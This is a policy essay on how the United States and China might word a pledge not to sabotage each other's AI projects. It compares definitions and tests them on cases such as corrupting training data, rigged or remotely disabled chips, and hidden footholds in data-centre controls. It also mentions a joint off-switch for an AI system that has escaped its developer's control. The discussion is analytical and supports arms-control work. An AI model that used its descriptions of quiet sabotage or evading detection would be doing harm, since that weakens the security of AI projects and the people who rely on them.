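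Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to pause production. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

Security was probably not Beijing's only reason. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and an unproved backdoor was a convenient argument for that. But Nvidia could not disprove the charge, since nobody can inspect tens of billions of transistors and certify that none has a hidden purpose. American officials had also given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, to catch smugglers. The trackers did not affect how the servers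 worked, but they showed that Washington was willing to hide devices in such equipment.

Nvidia has since accepted open tracking, at least for some customers. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving where a chip is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date. The announcement concerned verification, not remote disabling, but Chinese officials had warned the company against tracking features as well as backdoors, according to Vietnam Star.

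### Whether disclosure makes the difference

The working definition of sabotage requires that the victim did not consent. A buyer who reads in the contract that a chip will stop working outside Malaysia, and buys it anyway, seems to have consented. Disclosure also lets the buyer keep other chips in reserve. If the restricted chips stop working, the buyer knows why and whom to call, and its government is less likely to suspect an unknown attacker.

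One objection is that a buyer with no other supplier hasn't really consented. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, says the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if "this can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it." This is consent of a sort, but it comes from someone who needs an export licence and has few other places to buy. Most contracts involve some pressure of this kind, and courts don't usually cancel them for it. If a pledge ignored all consent given under commercial pressure, it would recognise almost none. Chinese developers also have some choice, because they can buy domestic chips, although these are less powerful.

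A pledge is a promise to a state, and a Chinese company may accept a lock that its government would refuse. But the H20 dispute shows that Beijing can stop such purchases, so if it knowingly lets a locked chip into the country, Washington could fairly claim that China had accepted the lock too.

The terms a buyer accepted matter more than how freely the buyer accepted them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory buys chips with a disclosed lock that will stop them if anyone moves them out of a named data centre. The laboratory never moves them, but two years later, during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington orders the manufacturer to withhold the next signatures the chips need to keep running. The training run halts, along with whatever else the chips were doing. The laboratory owned the chips and had kept to the terms, and knowing about the lock did not amount to consenting to this use of it. The shutdown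 is therefore functional interference, and Beijing might well take it for the opening move of a war.

A seller could try to avoid the problem by writing a broader condition, such as a right to disable the chips whenever national security requires it. The buyer would then have agreed in advance to almost any shutdown, and governments should not be able to escape a pledge this easily. A workable rule would exempt a disclosed lock only if the seller had stated a specific trigger before the sale and the buyer had then set it off, for example by moving the chips to a forbidden country. A decision by the US government would not qualify as a trigger.

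Remotely disabling equipment can be harmless to a rival, even in a crisis, if the rival doesn't own it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could remotely disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC owns those machines and has good reason to want that ability. Disabling them would deny China something it could have gained by invading, but wouldn't take away anything it already had.

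### Switches that two governments hold

Hendrycks and colleagues also list "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make MAIM more stable, but don't describe how one would work. The obvious model is the two-key system that Britain and the United States used for the Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain between 1958 and 1963. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and a launch needed both.

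For AI chips, the two keys could be digital signatures from Washington and Beijing. If a chip needed both signatures to keep running, either government could stop it by withholding its own. This would give each of them the power that MAIM assumes they already have, without having to hack the other's cooling system. It would also let a government halt its rival's chips just because it was behind in the race. If instead a chip stopped only when both governments signed an order, neither could use the switch against the other. This arrangement couldn't restrain a government determined to race, because that government would refuse to sign, but it might still be useful in an emergency that frightened both, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

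Either version would differ from a lock that the United States alone controlled, because both states would have agreed to it and both would be exposed. Using the switch as agreed would not be sabotage, even though it would stop machines mid-task. Getting it built would be harder. China would have to put the switch in its own chips as well as the American ones it buys, and the United States would have to let China hold a key to American data centres. Each would also want proof that the other had no hidden stock of chips without the switch, which would take far more inspection than a declaratory pledge provides.

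## How a narrow definition can empty a pledge

A government that wants credit for restraint but also wants to keep slowing its rival's AI projects can pledge not to commit sabotage and define sabotage narrowly. It might renounce only destructive attacks and remain free to use any method that doesn't damage equipment or erase data. How much the rival gains from the pledge depends on what the government does instead.

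### Moving to whatever the pledge allows

A pledge changes which methods a government may use to slow its rival, but the government may want to slow it just as much as before. If so, it will turn to the methods the pledge allows. The rival then suffers less harm overall, but the reduction is smaller than the harm the forbidden methods used to cause. The government may still receive praise and even concessions as if it had eliminated all of that harm.

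Something similar happened under the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped total battleship tonnage but set only a maximum size and gun calibre for each cruiser. The naval powers soon built cruisers up to that size, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to cap total cruiser tonnage too.

A pledge that covers only destructive attacks may do little to protect a rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government has three ways to delay a rival laboratory but can carry out only two. Cutting off the laboratory's power with explosives delays it by six months, corrupting a training run by five, and supplying chips rigged to fail early by four. With no pledge, the government chooses the explosives and the corrupted run, which together delay the laboratory by 11 months. If the government renounces destructive attacks, it corrupts the run and supplies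 the rigged chips, arguing that chips which were never sound can't be "damaged". The delay is then nine months. The pledge has shortened it by only two months, although an observer who saw the government give up explosives might think the pledge had more than halved the harm.

The saving equals the delay from the forbidden operation minus the delay from the best permitted operation that the government wasn't already using. In this case that is six minus four. Other invented numbers give very different results:

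| Situation | Delay with no pledge | Delay if the pledge bars destructive attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 11 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| Rigged chips cause only 1 month of delay | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Corrupted run causes 2 months, rigged chips 1 | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Government can afford all three operations | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
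| Explosives cause only 3 months of delay | 9 months | 9 months | None |

When the remaining methods are weak, the narrow pledge prevents most of the delay it appears to prevent. It also spares the laboratory the full six months of delay if the government has the resources for all three operations, because the government would already be using the other two methods and could not switch to them. The laboratory would still lose nine months. If explosives were never the best option, the pledge changes nothing.

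The laboratory could even end up worse off. Suppose it trusts the promise and relaxes its security, so that a corrupted run now delays it by seven months and rigged chips by five. Its total delay rises from 11 months to 12.

The arithmetic is crude, partly because delays overlap. A laboratory without power, for example, has no training run to corrupt. The example also assumes the government wants to do as much harm after the pledge as before. A government that signs because relations are improving may want to do less, and officials who must explain to a minister why an operation complies with the pledge may drop some operations that it technically allows. But if the government signs mainly for the praise, the assumption is probably about right.

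### Why a failed training run makes good cover

AI projects suit this kind of evasion because they often fail without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Most of the interruptions came from faulty hardware. An engineer who sees a few more failures than usual will suspect a bad batch of chips or a software bug long before suspecting a foreign government, and will nearly always be right. A training run can also finish without interruption and still produce a disappointing model, for reasons nobody ever identifies.

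Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage. They advise states to develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to resort to missiles, and they expect some of these attacks to cause severe disruption "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They therefore already recommend the methods that a narrow pledge would leave open.

Destructive attacks may also be less useful than they look. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. They also expect AI to make covert attacks harder to trace, because it could imitate another country's coding style. If they are right on both points, a government that renounced only destructive attacks would give up something it hardly needed, as in the last row of the table.

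Still, only so much delay can pass for bad luck. A laboratory that loses an afternoon will restart the run, but one that loses five months will investigate, so the saboteur has to choose between staying hidden and doing much damage. The unpredictability that hides sabotage also makes it hard for the saboteur to know whether it worked, since a poor model might have been poor anyway. Five months may be too high an estimate of the delay an unnoticed operation could cause. If quiet methods cause less, a narrow pledge is worth more than the original example suggests.

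### Counting the risk of war

Defenders of narrow pledges can reply that the main purpose of a no-sabotage pledge may be to prevent a war, so months of delay are the wrong measure of its value. Some kinds of sabotage are much more likely than others to start a war.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blowing up the power supply carries a 10 per cent risk of war, while corrupting the run and rigging the chips carry a 1 per cent risk each. Without a pledge, the two operations the government chooses carry a combined risk of about 11 per cent. If a pledge rules out destructive attack, the government is left with the other two operations, and the combined risk falls to about 2 per cent. The pledge therefore reduces the risk of war by more than four fifths, although it reduces the delay by less than a fifth.

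This reply holds only if quiet interference is safer. Wildeford and Delaney think a missile strike on a data centre would probably provoke a worse response than a cyberattack, but they add that the 2018 US nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If each quiet operation carried a 6 per cent risk of war, the pledge would reduce the total risk only from about 15 per cent to 12 per cent. Past cyberattacks suggest that the risk per operation is lower than 6 per cent, though the stakes here would be higher.

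Clear rules are also easier to keep. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Everyone understands a rule against any gas, whereas a rule that allows some gas leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. Similarly, an explosion at a data centre is hard to dispute, but experts could argue for years about whether somebody made a model 3 per cent worse at programming.

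### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

The United States has already made a very narrow pledge of this kind about weapons in space. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the country would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", according to the White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing* (2022). A direct-ascent missile climbs from the Earth and hits a satellite passing overhead. The main reason for the pledge was the debris from such tests, which can stay in orbit for decades and hit other satellites. According to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by the American space-security group Secure World Foundation, a Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

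Nearly every word narrows the U.S. pledge not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing. Because the pledge covers only "destructive" tests, the United States can still fire such a missile at an imaginary target, as Panda and Silverstein (2022) note in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*. "Direct-ascent" leaves out weapons already in orbit. "Testing" leaves out building the missiles, and even firing them at an enemy's satellites in a war. The pledge also doesn't cover jamming, lasers or cyberattacks.

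The US anti-satellite pledge also required little change from the United States. Panda and Silverstein say that it largely stated what had been American practice since 2008, when the US last destroyed a satellite with a missile. They expected any new American anti-satellite weapons to be of other types, because a direct-ascent strike is "highly escalatory", immediately traceable and impossible to undo. A critic could say that Washington gave up a weapon it didn't want, though a defender could answer that these drawbacks are very good reasons for every country to give it up.

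By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same commitment. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly also voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make it. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported. Only these three countries and the United States have carried out such tests, so every country that followed the American example promised not to do something it had never done.

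No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile between Russia's test in November 2021 and the end of 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the pledge works, because there had been only four such tests in the previous 15 years. At that rate, a four-year gap would happen by chance about one time in three. The American restraint is also easy to reverse, because Congress has never made it law, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* pointed out in October 2026.

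Competition has grown quickly in areas the pledge doesn't cover. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. It also finds that countries are developing both destructive and non-destructive weapons against satellites but using only the non-destructive ones in current conflicts. The US Space Force confirmed in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit, according to *U.S. Admits It Has Weapons In Orbit* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* describes them as co-orbital, meaning they travel in orbit like their targets, so they don't breach the American pledge. *China’s recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Chinese test followed the American disclosure.

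The pledge probably caused little of this apparent substitution. Jamming and hacking were already more useful than blowing up satellites, and Russia and China, which never made the pledge, have moved in the same direction. Jamming also doesn't defeat the pledge's main purpose, which was to limit debris. If the purpose had been to keep satellites working, the pledge would have been nearly empty.

A pledge against destructive attacks on AI projects would face the same problem. Governments can tolerate some quiet interference if their aim is to prevent a war, but the pledge would not protect a laboratory's training runs from that interference.

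### India and Pakistan's promise not to attack nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have kept a different kind of narrow promise for more than three decades. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials feared that India would do the same to their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 that took effect in January 1991. Each side must not undertake, encourage or take part in, directly or indirectly, "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other country. The agreement's definition of these sites covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear material.

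Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its facilities with their latitude and longitude. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and did so for the 35th year running on 1 January 2026. The agreement has no inspectors, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

The promise has survived repeated fighting, and neither India nor Pakistan is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites. The two countries fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, massed troops on their border in 2001 and 2002, and bombed each other's territory in 2019. In May 2025, when they exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, rumours spread that India had hit the Kirana Hills, an area long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani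 nuclear facility.

The agreement between India and Pakistan is harder to evade than the American pledge, which forbids testing one type of weapon and so lets a government comply by using another. India and Pakistan agreed not to take actions meant to damage each other's nuclear sites, so a bomb, a hired saboteur and a computer worm would all break the agreement if they were meant to damage a reactor. The words "encouraging" and "indirectly" also make it hard for either government to evade the agreement by acting through a militant group. The two countries can still harm each other elsewhere, and they do. They can also spy on each other's nuclear sites, and perhaps interrupt a plant's work without damaging it.

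The agreement's success doesn't mean that a similar promise would work for AI. Bombing a reactor in Punjab could spread radioactive material over both countries, so each had a selfish reason for restraint apart from the agreement, whereas destroying AI chips would not send fallout back across the Pacific. In 35 years, neither India nor Pakistan has had to decide whether to keep its promise while believing that a listed site was about to give the other permanent superiority, which is the situation MAIM describes.

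### The campaign against American data centres

Defining sabotage more broadly is the obvious way to prevent substitution, but the definition can easily become too broad. Some American commentators have already called social media posts sabotage.

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, a report on accounts it had banned. The people behind one group of accounts, which the report called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices, including comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material beside links to genuine news stories, with the operators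 posing as ordinary Americans.

OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread, and found that most of the posts drew little or no response. Its report describes a covert attempt to manipulate "a legitimate debate". It doesn't use the word "sabotage", although OpenAI depends on data centres and so might have had reason to.

Others used the word "sabotage" less carefully. Weeks before OpenAI's report, Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute warned in an interview of a Chinese influence campaign to "sabotage" the expansion of American AI (summarised in Probe International's *The CCP’s war on American AI*, 2026). In September, Eastman's *China’s Three-Front War on American AI* (2026) opened with OpenAI's findings and listed the three fronts as "Sabotage, Theft, and Espionage".

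The campaign was dishonest, and it may well have been meant to slow American AI. But a comic strip about electricity prices doesn't impair anything a laboratory already has. It could only work by persuading Americans to oppose a building that doesn't exist yet, which they are entitled to do whatever their reasons.

It would also be very hard to measure how much delay the campaign had caused. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reports that X later found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting on the subject. She also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since early spring. By one estimate, opposition campaigns have delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, and 200 accounts can't explain much of that. The company Graphika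 has tracked the opposition on social media for a year, and an analyst there, quoted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, had seen no evidence of organised or large-scale foreign influence. If sabotage included persuasion, officials could treat residents who object to a substation as part of a foreign attack.

American officials have their own reasons to avoid a definition of sabotage that includes covert persuasion. Reuters reported in 2024 that the CIA, on Trump's orders, had used fake online identities to turn Chinese public opinion against the government, and that the Pentagon had secretly spread doubts about Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Neither operation was about AI, but both would make it awkward for the United States to argue that covert persuasion is a form of sabotage. That idea is closer to China's position than to America's. In 2009 China, Russia and other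 members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed an agreement that defined "information war" to include mass psychological manipulation meant to destabilise a society. Western governments have resisted such language for years because it treats speech as a kind of weapon.

### Everyone in breach from the first day

Adding trade policy to the pledge would make the problem worse. It would answer the complaint that a narrow pledge is unequal, but American chip controls and Chinese rare earth restrictions would then both count as sabotage, so both governments would be in breach as soon as they made the pledge.

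A pledge so broad that every government is already breaking it gives little protection against serious breaches. When English courts hanged people for stealing a lamb, a thief had little reason not to take a sheep instead. A government already accused of sabotage over its export rules loses little more by corrupting a training run, and it can describe the corrupted run as an answer to the other side's sabotage.

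Under the broad pledge, other countries would also learn very little from an accusation of sabotage. Washington could cite China's rare earth licences as soon as the pledge took effect, Beijing could cite the chip rules, and both charges would be true even if nobody had attacked a data centre. Under a narrow pledge, a charge of sabotage would allege a physical attack, and other governments could ask for evidence of it.

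## Four possible wordings tested on the same cases

A government can compare narrow and broad definitions of sabotage by applying each to the same acts. The four promises below are only illustrations.

- **A.** We will not physically damage the equipment or buildings of your AI projects, or permanently erase their data.
- **B.** We will not, without your consent, deliberately impair your AI systems or the training runs, data, equipment and power supplies behind them.
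- **C.** We will keep promise B, and we will not plant access or hide alterations that would let us break it.
- **D.** We will keep promise C, and we will neither steal your model weights nor impose denial measures aimed at your civilian AI.

### Ten cases

In each case below, a government acts against a leading commercial laboratory in the rival country. The laboratory sells a chatbot to the public and has a contract with its own country's military.

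| Act | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence to export chips to the laboratory | No breach | No breach | No breach | Disputed |
| Banning its own researchers from travelling to work there | No breach | No breach | No breach | Disputed |
| Intercepting the laboratory's messages | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Copying its model weights | No breach | No breach | Depends on the method | Breach |
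| Keeping a dormant foothold in its cooling controls | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Supplying a chip with a hidden disabling function | No breach | No breach until used | Breach | Breach |
| Supplying a chip with a disclosed location lock | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Corrupting its training data | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Cutting its power without physical damage | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
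| Hitting its data centre with a missile | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

A government can corrupt training data without breaking wording A, even if the laboratory has to throw away a finished model, because the intruder adds false material and erases nothing. Wording B mentions training runs because a model trained on corrupted data was never sound, and the intruder's government could otherwise claim that it had impaired nothing.

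A lawyer could argue that the power cut breaks A because it permanently erases data. A training run holds its latest results in the chips' memory and saves them at intervals, so a sudden loss of power destroys whatever the run has produced since the last save, perhaps an hour's work. The drafters could avoid this argument by limiting A to stored data.

Using the hidden disabling function would break B but not A, because it stops the chip without damaging it. The disclosed lock breaks none of the four, as long as it stops the chip only on the condition stated in the contract. C doesn't cover it because the seller hasn't hidden it, and D doesn't because the laboratory gets its chip.

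Whether copying weights breaks C depends on how the thief does it. A hacker who can copy the weights over the network can often alter them too, so C forbids the access. A bribed employee who walks out with a copy on a drive does not break C, because the employee has planted nothing. The laboratory loses the same thing either way, so drafters have good reason to state whether the pledge covers theft. Intercepted messages raise a similar problem. Tapping a cable outside the building breaches none of the four wordings, but reading the messages with an administrator's stolen password might break C.

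The two disputes under D are about different words. The dispute over the refused licence is about "civilian", because the laboratory's military customer may use the same model as everybody else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work identically. They would like leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Until such standards exist, an exporting government could call nearly any laboratory military. The dispute over the travel ban is about "aimed at". Beijing could say that it keeps its researchers at home to protect Chinese secrets, not to slow American AI, and that might well be true.

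### Whether Washington and Beijing would make these promises

Most of the judgments below about what the two governments would accept are inferences from what they have said and done on related subjects.

| Wording | Would Washington make it? | Would Beijing make it? | Could outsiders recognise a breach? | What harm does it leave open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probably | Probably | Usually | Most interference, and all preparation, theft and denial |
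| B | Possibly | Possibly | Sometimes | Preparation, theft and denial |
| C | Unlikely | Possibly, on paper | Rarely, though a discovered foothold is evidence | Denial and some theft |
| D | No | Unlikely | Denial easily, theft rarely | Spying, and denial aimed at military AI |

The firmest entry is Washington's refusal of D. AsiaOne reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "proper chip restrictions" would be in place and called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a defence will not promise to stop protecting it. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected Congress and regulators to tighten the controls further after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month.

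Washington's position on the other wordings has to be inferred. It might hesitate even over A, because it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and may want to keep the same option against an AI project it fears. But bombing a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons, is a much less usable option, so Washington should lose little by giving it up. Washington may have some interest in something like B. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the September summit. A mutual ban on impairment would be one answer to that complaint, though it would bind American hackers too. C would require Washington to give up footholds of the kind it has reportedly kept in Russia's power grid, and nothing it has said suggests that it would.

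Beijing has already accepted a voluntary UN norm against impairing critical infrastructure, so it could probably accept A and might accept B. It would probably want a statement that accepting either one did not mean approving chip controls.

C would appeal to Beijing more than to Washington. MacCarthy writes that the Chinese authorities don't want American chips in the country's AI systems because the United States could exploit the weakness whenever it wanted. In its 2020 data security initiative, China also asked suppliers not to install backdoors. China would find the ban on planted access less welcome, but it denies being behind the Volt Typhoon intrusions, so it could promise to give up the practice without publicly conceding anything, though the promise would convince hardly anyone in Washington.

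Beijing's complaints seem to support D. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries. But D would also apply to China, and could cover its rare earth licences and its travel bans on researchers. Beijing would probably be much more willing to demand the clause on denial measures than to promise to follow it.

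### Recognising a breach, and what remains permitted

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, studies how states might avert attacks on one another's AGI projects. According to the editors' summary, a large missile strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay hidden, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. A is therefore much easier to check than B, except for A's clause on erased data, since an intruder can wipe a disk as secretly as he can corrupt a file.

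C makes proof easier in one respect, because a laboratory that finds an outsider's program in its cooling controls doesn't have to show that the program broke anything or that sabotage made a model perform poorly. It still has to find the program and work out who put it there. Export refusals are often public, so disputes under D would be about whether a refusal was aimed at civilian AI.

None of the four wordings covers assassination. An engineer is not equipment, data or a power supply, so a government could kill one and claim, absurdly, that it had kept its promise. The killing would be a grave offence under other rules, but it would be easy to add "or harm the people who work on them" to wording A, and every later wording should repeat that phrase.

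B covers the quieter methods a government could switch to in order to evade A. C also forbids preparing for a sudden attack, which is probably the most dangerous thing that B permits. Neither covers chip controls. Of the four wordings, B is the broadest that both governments seem at all likely to accept, but Beijing would have to be persuaded that it was worth having without any relief from chip controls.

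### A draft treaty that permits sabotage

Published proposals offer little wording to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues call attacks on rival AI projects "maiming attacks", but the term identifies only the target and does not specify which acts count as attacks. Barnett and Scher ask whether an international agreement should codify the red lines in a world where states threaten to sabotage one another, but they do not answer the question.

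Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, later drafted a far more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most advanced AI development. They think superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

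Article XII of the draft lets members take "Protective Actions" to stop a forbidden project, including "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. A member may act against another member or a country that has never joined if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, avoid collateral harm where practical, and end once the threat has gone. The acting state must also publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, once security permits.

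Except in emergencies, sabotage would come only after milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues thus treat denial as a lesser step than sabotage, as most export-control officials would. Their rules would normally allow sales of AI chips between members and block sales to non-members. A country could therefore lose its chip supply for not joining the treaty, and then have its data centre bombed if it still built a large model.

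Under the draft, the other members should also not treat a properly limited attack as a provocation or retaliate against it. But the treaty wouldn't bind a state that hadn't joined. If such a state lost a data centre, it would keep whatever rights it has under the UN Charter and could reasonably regard the attack as an act of war. An executive council would review each action afterwards, but this would protect members less than it appears to, because the council decides by consensus and its first two members are the United States and China. If either attacked the other, it could presumably block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

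This treaty would treat several of the ten cases differently from C. It would protect each member's "national technical means" of verification from interference. That phrase comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the draft's definition adds "cyber" to satellites and other sensors. The treaty could therefore protect a spy's foothold in a data centre if the foothold served verification and complied with international law. The draft also provides for chips that the executive council could disable remotely if inspectors couldn't verify how the owner was using them. In a note on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option they left out of the draft, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's AI clusters.

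Someone who shares their view of the danger could not sign B without an exception for superintelligence. That exception would undo the promise, because rivals most want to sabotage projects that seem close to superintelligence. The MIRI treaty at least ties permission to sabotage to a limit that everyone accepts in advance and that inspections check. Under a bare pledge, each government would decide for itself when its rival had gone too far.

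The same authors also describe a modest first step, which they present as hypothetical and do not recommend. The two countries' leaders would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. This promise resembles a no-sabotage pledge but covers different acts and targets. It would forbid an AI-driven attack on the grid that feeds a data centre, but not an attack by human hackers, and it does not name AI data centres.

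### Purpose or effect

Drafters have to decide whether a breach depends on a government's purpose or on the effect of its act. A state breaks the pledge under a purpose test if it acts in order to slow its rival's AI, and under an effects test if its act does slow the rival's AI, whatever it intended.

Each test covers some acts that the other doesn't. Suppose an intruder corrupts a laboratory's training data, but the engineers' filters remove the false material before training starts. This is a breach under the purpose test but not under the effects test. If a government cuts the power to a naval base and the outage also stops a nearby data centre, that is a breach only under the effects test. Refusing a chip licence is a breach under the purpose test if officials wanted to hold China back, but under the effects test only if the laboratory couldn't get equally good chips elsewhere.

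A purpose test requires evidence of a government's motives, which outsiders rarely have. An effects test requires proof of what caused a delay, and would also count accidents and ordinary competition as violations.

B requires a narrower kind of intent, namely that the government meant to impair the system, whatever its reason. A state that corrupts training data breaks B whether it does so to protect humanity from superintelligence or to help its own companies. An accidental power cut does not breach B. The naval base case remains difficult because the government meant to cut the power but not to stop the data centre. Drafters could cover it by adding harm that the government knew would follow, although military planners would object that they can't always avoid a shared grid.

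Scher and colleagues address the problem of proof with a presumption. Their treaty bans work towards superintelligence, which sounds like a purpose test, but any unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating it. A pledge could likewise presume that anyone who secretly enters a laboratory's cooling controls intends to impair them. This would also cover spies who only wanted to read the temperatures, which seems acceptable.

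### Other drafting devices

To reassure Washington, the pledge could state that nothing in it limits either country's control of its exports. Beijing could object that signing this would make China appear to accept controls that it calls coercion. A more neutral clause could state that making the pledge does not mean accepting the other government's view of export controls. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 handled territorial claims this way. Under Article IV, a country that joined did not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. The treaty has worked even though the claims remain.

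If a reservation protects "export controls" in general, Washington could also use it as an excuse to order a manufacturer to shut down chips that a Chinese laboratory already uses. The reservation should therefore protect only refusals to supply something new.

A list of protected facilities would show which buildings the pledge covers, as the lists India and Pakistan exchange do for nuclear sites. The register in the MIRI draft would be much more intrusive. Each country would report the location, type and number of chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and update the register at least every 90 days.

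An attacker could also use such a list to choose targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage, because consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A government would have to either trust a rival it already suspects with the locations of its secret data centres or leave them unprotected. Sites with several uses are a further problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, mainly because inspectors might otherwise learn military secrets. This separation would also let a government list a data centre without asking its rival to spare a military base. A pledge could present the listed sites as examples and protect unlisted ones too.

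Another approach is to ban impairment firmly now and discuss denial in separate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two subjects kept apart. They point out that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, also thinks such controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. After Shenzhen, Bessent similarly said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

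The objection is that China would give up sabotage at once and might get nothing from the second set of talks. If MacCarthy is right that export controls mostly push China to make its own chips, relief from them would be worth less over time, and the objection may weaken. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably object to the first half of the arrangement, because they think the dialogue should not aim even for shared norms, let alone a ban.

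The two governments could also publish an understanding alongside the pledge, explaining how the pledge applies to particular cases. It could state that refusing an export licence is outside the pledge and that corrupting training data is a breach. If the governments couldn't agree on every case, each could publish its own reading, so they would at least know where they differed before either accused the other of a breach.

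Governments may not want to say openly that a rival is allowed to read their laboratories' email, so the understanding would have to describe spying as something the pledge doesn't address. It would also be a second text whose meaning lawyers could dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union attached a set of agreed statements to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, including one on defences that used new physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration cited that statement to argue that the treaty let it develop and test such defences in space, though most of the American negotiators said they had never intended this.
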